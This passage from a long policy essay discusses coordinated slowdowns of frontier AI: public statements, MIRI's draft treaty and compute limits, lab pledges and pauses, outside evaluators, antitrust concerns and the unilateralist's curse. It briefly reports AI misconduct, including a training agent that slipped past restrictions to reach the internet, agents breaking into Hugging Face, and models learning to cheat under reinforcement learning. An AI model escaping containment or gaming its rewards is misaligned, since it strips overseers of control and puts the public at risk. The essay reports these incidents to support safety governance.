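Hibbard also made a moral argument that did not depend on his regulation: people who respect humanity enough to want a good outcome for it should respect it enough to get the public's consent. Without that consent, the builders of a superintelligence decide for everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) add that on the present course, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. Nobody would have chosen those people, even if they were careful and well-meaning.

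Building broad agreement first is the main idea behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to stay in place until there is both broad agreement among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

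The signatories agree about little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted more than 134,000 signatures.

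The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because the 95% who didn't support unregulated development may include people who want their country to develop superintelligence first under sensible rules, and people with no opinion.

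Some people who fear superintelligence don't think the public should have a veto. One reader of Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) would have signed a statement that contained only the scientific condition, without the requirement for public buy-in. He listed good things that were once unpopular, including the smallpox vaccine, seatbelts and unleaded petrol. Another reader replied that humanity could have a say without holding a referendum. The comparison with vaccines is weak while superintelligence might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to regret the mistake. It is stronger once scientists agree that the danger has passed, since a public refusal could then leave people dying of curable diseases. The signatories have not said how anyone would measure public buy-in or which public would count.

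A second reason to start with agreement is that people who privately want to slow down may do nothing because each thinks the others disagree. The institute meant its statement to create common knowledge, meaning that people know many experts oppose the race and know that everyone else knows it too. Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading AI company would have signed but feared for his career. He invited such people to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did too.

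Nine months later, more than 1,200 of the labs' staff, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pachocki at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI. They acknowledged that no single lab could risk slowing down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

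Governments have a similar problem. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing don't need to trust each other, but that each needs to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it, or suspicion becomes an excuse to race. American officials who assume that China ignores safety may not know that its researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. However, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also plan a channel for warning each other about AI accidents.

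The most practical reason to seek agreement is that a halt does little if capable actors stay outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The lab head, whose rivals are only a few months behind, would gain even less time by stopping alone. These delays might be worthwhile if someone used them to persuade the next holdout to join, but few people expect alignment to be solved in six months.

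### MIRI's off switch and halt

MIRI's current plan has two parts, and countries could begin the first without agreeing on the second. The first, which MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research (2026) calls the "off switch", is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody was running one in secret. The second, the "halt", is the use of that machinery to stop frontier development, probably for a long time. MIRI argues that giving humanity the ability to stop a potentially catastrophic technology should be uncontroversial, and that work should start now because the machinery could take years to build. An AI disaster might then persuade governments to pause briefly, and they could use the pause to arrange a longer one.

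MIRI considers three alternatives and thinks all of them are too dangerous. If the US government raced to superintelligence, it would probably lose control of what it built, and rivals might attack first. If governments mostly left the companies alone, nothing would address the risk of losing control of AI. If countries threatened to sabotage each other's projects, they might keep AI weak for a while, but they might also start a war.

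Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted the agreement itself. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other countries would join over time. The draft sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
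| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

The agreement's upper limit is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI. People could keep using the models they already have.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Coalition governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and their intelligence agencies. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Until engineers could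 build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the facilities to check whether the owners were running old models or training new ones.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half capacity perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, they would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper limit in about four years. A small group could therefore break the approval rule with equipment that inspectors are not required to visit, but it would need to hide a much larger cluster to train a prohibited model in a reasonable time.

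Counting chips would not be enough for long. Each year, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's number. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A single discovery can also cut the number sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

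For this reason the draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could plausibly track them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Training runs between the two limits would have to use approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

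MIRI's plan is the sort of answer Yudkowsky demanded in 2003, and much of it resembles Hibbard's draft. Hibbard also proposed a computing threshold, control of the chip supply, inspectors and a treaty body. His guess at the threshold, 10¹⁵ operations a second, would now cover a single H100 chip. MIRI has dropped his attempt to tell AIs what to value. Its plan also cannot work without China, whose cooperation Hibbard hoped not to need. He expected non-democracies to keep disappearing and thought the democracies might reach a safe superintelligence first.

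A system that tracks researchers and puts every large computer under official supervision could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think a company or state with an obedient superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom. They are probably right, but people would still live under the inspections for decades and would have to trust the governments in charge to use them only for AI.

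### Agreeing on the goal before the means

Many people have complained to Tegmark that the 2025 statement doesn't define its terms as a law would. He replied that experts can settle the wording once the political will exists. He pointed out that legislators defined "child" and "pornography" only after broad agreement that the law should ban child pornography. One supporter added that the goal is much more widely shared than any strategy for reaching it, and that agreement sometimes works without a law. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules.

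An OpenAI employee who refused to sign thought this was the wrong order. He said nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how working towards it differs from working on AI in general, and that a prohibition would drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret. Another critic said campaigners for a ban imagine they can argue so persuasively that the world will just follow their advice. He wanted them to start from something like the New START nuclear treaty and explain how a far wider agreement could come about while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan.

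Tegmark's comparison with child pornography isn't quite right, because in that case people already knew roughly what they wanted to ban. A lab can sincerely oppose superintelligence and believe that its next model falls short of it. The meaning of the word has also become less clear since 2025. American officials now use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, which he called "almost completely good". He almost certainly did not mean the machine that Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit.

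A vague goal can also produce a weak law. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, but a company may still develop the banned systems internally, and the main penalty is a fine after a violation. If legislators treated superintelligence the same way, a company might be penalized only after it had caused a catastrophe.

Even so, Tegmark's order has some merit. Until people agree that they want to prevent superintelligence, they have no way to judge whether a proposed definition is too loose. MIRI's draft also shows that a workable rule doesn't need a definition. It prohibits training above a set amount of computation, which inspectors can measure even when philosophers disagree about intelligence. The critics' question about politics is harder to answer, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

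### The least willing party

If an agreement needs everyone to join, the most reluctant member can decide what is in it, as in Varian's weakest-link model. The two statements by AI experts and lab staff fit this pattern. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the US frontier labs, and none of them signed. Amodei did sign "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, but that statement asks for less and does not yet call on anyone to slow down.

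Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded it, and the public learned of it from a television interview with the US treasury secretary. Chinese state media have warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now.

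MIRI proposes starting with small steps, such as sharing information, and adding more demanding ones as leaders become more worried. Not every country would have to be willing, because the United States and China, if both were frightened enough, could offer others security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that still refused. Critch's "pivotal outcomes" would likewise let several states build up protection gradually. Arms control has often grown in this way, so the approach is reasonable, but governments may take the easy steps and then stop. The off switch would also require China and the United States to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres before anyone had agreed to halt, and the US president opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

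### Hidden chips and secret projects

Each government would expect the other to cheat, so Scher and colleagues reject a system in which owners voluntarily report their chips, or one that monitors only new chips. Older chips may soon be a small share of the world's supply, but there could still be enough of them for a secret project. Engineers cannot solve the problem remotely either, because an owner whose location is unknown can refuse to install the monitoring software.

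Inspectors can miss some chips as long as they find a dangerous project before it finishes, and secrecy gives them more time by slowing the project down. Hibbard argued in 2003 that outlaws would struggle to hide large computers and expert designers, and that their members quarrel and inform on each other. This seems plausible for a company or a criminal gang, but it is less reassuring for a state that can guard its own sites and imprison informers.

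An open breach might be more dangerous than a secret one. Because the draft leaves existing chips in use, a country that withdrew would already have the equipment to attempt superintelligence quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories instead, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker arrangement because it keeps the benefits of today's AI and seemed more politically acceptable.

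Inspection gets harder over time, because each algorithmic improvement made despite the research ban reduces the number of chips a cheat has to hide, and a different approach to AI might need very few. Scher and colleagues expect the halt may have to last decades, until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might eventually have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

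## The case for moving first in order to bring others along

People in the middle group want a company or country to take the safety steps it can manage alone without waiting for a treaty, and to offer to take the more demanding ones if others do too. They hope the early steps will make it easier to agree on the rest.

The lab head could let outside inspectors into her building this month without asking anybody. She could then promise to halve the speed of her research if her three rivals do the same and admit the same inspectors. Her rivals would have some reason to believe her, because the inspectors would report any cheating. If they refuse, she will have lost very little, and her own models will probably be a bit safer.

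### What a company can afford alone

Admitting outside evaluators burdens a company about equally whether or not its rivals do the same, and the evaluators may catch mistakes its own staff missed. A short pause uses up some of the company's lead but gives it time to fix a particular fault. A lasting slowdown sets the company further back every month, and once a less careful lab has moved ahead, the slowdown no longer delays the most dangerous model.

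How long a company can slow down alone depends on its lead. Suppose its nearest rival would need L months at full speed to reach the point where the company is now. If the company continues at a fraction f of full speed and the rival carries on as before, the rival catches up after L / (1 − f) months:

| Speed the leader keeps | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 months | 60 months |
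| 50% | 4 months | 12 months |
| 0% (a full stop) | 2 months | 6 months |

MIRI estimates the American lead over China at roughly six months. The calculation is crude, because a rival that learns mainly by copying will slow down when the leader does, and one that sees a chance to win may speed up. But it shows why a company can sustain a mild slowdown for years but a complete stop only briefly. If the rival slows by the same proportion, it never catches up. A company may therefore lose no ground in a slowdown that would ruin it if it acted alone, so it makes sense to offer to slow down on the condition that its competitors do too.

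Steps that are easy to take alone still have to influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, and he accepts that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

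Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, considers this a poor trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even the best behaviour on offer is far from adequate. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in.

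### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were inadequate for their dangers, regardless of what its competitors were doing. Supporters of such policies hoped that other companies would adopt similar ones and that legislators would later make the common practice a legal minimum.

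Some of this happened. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, and in 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that makes the largest developers publish theirs. But the practice that spread was writing down risks and safeguards, which is easy. California did not require developers to promise to stop. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy separately, so even this easy step may have been weakened when it became law.

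In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the new policy, quoted by Futurism, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that its safety research would go out of date during a pause as the rest of the industry built more powerful models.

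This is a good argument against a long pause by a company with close rivals. But it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause and was further from having to do it. Someone who held the middle position would have made the pause conditional from the start. By promising it unconditionally and then withdrawing, Anthropic gave its rivals and the public a reason to discount its later promises.

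In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, Tegmark argues that the companies created the problem themselves, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a little hard on Anthropic. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an attack on Amodei in The American Conservative, notes that he told a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should control the development of AI models and set up a system for testing and auditing them. The criticism is fairer when applied to the industry as a whole, which mostly preferred to write its own rules.

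### OpenAI's two pauses

A few months later OpenAI did pause, twice, without waiting for anyone. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August the company announced that it would suspend some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This training rewards a model for succeeding at a task, so the model can also learn to cheat if cheating works. OpenAI also slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight.

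The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around the restrictions that should have kept it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It restarted its other frontier training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

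By then OpenAI had good reason to distrust its own precautions. After the July break-in it had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging. When it had AI agents attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one (company account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, without any internet access.

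Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone could justify cutting its data centres off from the internet, which he said would practically mean moving research teams to the sites, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI seems to have found an easier way than he had in mind. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, according to *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom. The two competitors therefore made similar changes within weeks and without a treaty, but both had disclosed incidents of their own, so neither necessarily influenced the other.

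The pauses show that a leading lab can stop despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that it could slow down for years. OpenAI had a specific fault to repair each time, and another break-in could have harmed it far more than losing eleven days of training. A company that slows down because of what its next model might do has no such repair to finish and no obvious date to resume.

### Nine hours in September

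Between the two pauses, industry leaders changed what they said in public. Shortly before that change, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety worries reached the mainstream with that resignation. Coxon needed nobody's agreement to resign, and he bore most of the burden himself. His influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed people for weeks.

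On 12 September, Amodei published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the break-in had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believed even an extra year or two would let them greatly reduce the risk.

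Amodei proposed three steps, which need increasing amounts of agreement:

1. Each frontier lab admits a team of outside evaluators and gives them roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and with China in particular.

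Only the least demanding step was unconditional. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also wanted to increase that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and protecting American models from theft. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two goals are logically consistent, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, but they are harder to reconcile politically. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, and a country that sees the second step this way will be harder to recruit for the third.

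How much the lead matters is disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies also count. If a small Chinese lead would be less disastrous than Amodei thinks, American labs could safely slow down by more than he allows.

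For the third step, Amodei described four possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests of models before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while letting each side keep its deterrent. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, so his first step might eventually make the third possible if China agreed to let them in.

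Amodei's rivals publicly agreed with him within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), his essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". In an interview released that day, he said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

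Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the whole thing was either an election trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was daring the labs to do something he apparently thought harmful.

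The dare was still a reasonable test, because under the middle position a company has a good excuse for not slowing down drastically by itself, but not for refusing to slow down at all. A lab with a two-month lead could work at 90% of full speed for well over a year before anyone caught up. Altman accepted part of the challenge. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that he expected safety measures to make progress slower than it could be. He didn't say how much slower, so nobody can check whether OpenAI slowed down.

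President Trump refused. Within three days of the essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. But on 29 September he unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee all of this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing.

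Just over two weeks after one company promised outside evaluation, six companies had committed to it, with the support of a president who rejected the essay's main argument. None of the accord's four requirements limits how fast anyone may advance.

### Evaluators in practice

Anthropic kept its promise fairly well. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to what METR publishes but cannot veto its findings,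 and METR can dispute the cuts in public.

These terms were not Anthropic's first offer. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. Even a small step has some drawbacks for the company taking it, and a company that designs the step itself will try to reduce them. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

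OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. These projects are useful, but each covers a narrow subject for a fixed period, whereas an employee usually has broader access with no end date.

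Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read its internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the break-in until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The company replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

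OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord commits companies to much less than Altman called for in September. It doesn't specify a testing method or a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so almost any serious arrangement would satisfy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had let in credible people without being forced to, but was clear that it had not done what Altman promised.

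Anthropic's example therefore led a rival to follow it, but only partly. A competitor can adopt a less demanding version of a practice under the same name, and a loose common standard makes this easier. This matters more for evaluators than for most safety measures, because evaluators are supposed to tell each lab whether the others are keeping their promises. A company considering slowing down only if OpenAI does too would want evaluators who can find out how fast OpenAI is advancing.

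### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Many critics thought the companies should not design any of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary for his newsletter, Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between evaluators and the officials who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas Anthropic can carry on as before if an evaluator such as METR publishes a critical report.

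Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that commercial rivals can restrain themselves as scientists sometimes do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Amodei agrees with much of this. He wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants the law to require evaluators, audits and speed limits at every frontier lab. His voluntary steps are meant to show that such a law is workable. Karpf's objection is strongest if no such law passes, since the public would then have an inspector without powers and might feel safer than it should.

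The American Conservative suspects that the law is Anthropic's real aim. It argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from younger companies that cannot afford to comply, and from freely available models that could undercut it. It also questions METR's independence, because METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

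Large companies often benefit from rules that burden small ones, so the concern about regulatory capture deserves attention whatever Amodei's motives are. But some of his requests fit the theory badly. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with the rules. A company seeking favorable regulations would normally ask for the opposite on both. The better safeguard against capture is to ask of each rule who would find it easiest to meet. For instance, a limit on the largest training runs would restrict Anthropic long before it affected a start-up.

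A harsher attack came on 18 November, when the signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promise it had dropped in February. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

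Amodei's defence in his second essay is still Anthropic's founding bet on having careful developers at the frontier. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

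That promise is weaker than the one Anthropic abandoned. The 2023 policy described in advance what would trigger a pause, while the new promise depends on Amodei changing his mind. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If competition were Amodei's only objection, he should say yes, but he also cites AI's benefits and his confidence that people can build it safely, and these would still count against a pause that everyone had agreed to. He has offered a conditional slowdown, and his critics are right that this falls short of a conditional stop.

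### Antitrust law and a common measure

When Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption, he meant for steps it could take alone. A company may slow its own work whenever it likes. If competitors agree to slow down together, each loses less ground than it would by slowing alone, but a court might treat the agreement as one to restrict output or hold back innovation. Such agreements can violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against them. Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection.

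*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let the labs discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules for such an important technology under a waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but he has a point, because firms that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop a product are well placed to discuss its price. A narrow waiver, with officials present and a published record, would reduce that danger and still allow an agreement on speed.

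An agreement also needs something to measure. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This proposal is closer to a conditional commitment than anything in Altman's September posts, because it would tie the pace of development to a shared test.

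The yardstick they suggested came from their colleague Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage of N words and at each point gives a probability, pᵢ, to the word that actually comes next. Its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives the right word a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and produces a single number, which is convenient for writing a limit. OpenAI had already released figures for its own models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

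Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, would be easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Labs that had reached the limit would therefore have a strong reason to do more of it. OpenAI suspended this kind of training in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

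A better measure would probably have to combine prediction with tests of what models can do as agents, and labs can game those tests too. Still, two competitors have published sensitive figures about their models within a few weeks of each other, although no contract or law required them to. They have not yet agreed on a number at which either would slow down.

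## How often acting on one's own judgement goes wrong

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. He expected them to do little harm and to give him something to hunt, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other Australians could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who disagreed with them to cause the damage.

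In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who takes it will usually be the one with the highest opinion of it, and that opinion is likely to be too high. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless. It is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

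### The chance that somebody misjudges

Suppose five labs have trained similar models, and any of them could publish its model's weights, the numbers people need to run it themselves. Let V be the true value to the world of publishing, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each lab head estimates V with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When publishing is harmful, a lab head correctly refuses if her error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N lab heads refuse with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that at least one of them publishes is therefore

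P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. If V = −1, F(1) is about 0.841, and each lab head gets it wrong 15.9% of the time. The risk grows quickly with the number of people who can act:

| People able to act | Chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
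| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% at four people, but their formula gives 49.9% for four, so passing 50% takes five people. The most optimistic of five people overestimates a step's value by 1.16 on average, enough to make a step worth −1 look slightly good.

People are less likely to take a catastrophic step by mistake than a mildly harmful one, unless their errors in judging it are proportionally larger. With V = −3 and the same errors, the chance that at least one of the five takes the step is only 0.7%. If the errors are also three times as large, the chance is 57.8% again and the damage is three times as great. Errors about AI catastrophe are probably large, because nobody has ever observed one and experts who have thought about it for years still disagree widely.

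### One mistaken objector

The same mathematics applies when any one person can block a step. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and he stays there because one giantess refuses. They call this spoiling an initiative. With five people and the same errors as before, the rule for making the decision matters a great deal:

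| Who has to agree | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| A majority | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42.2% |

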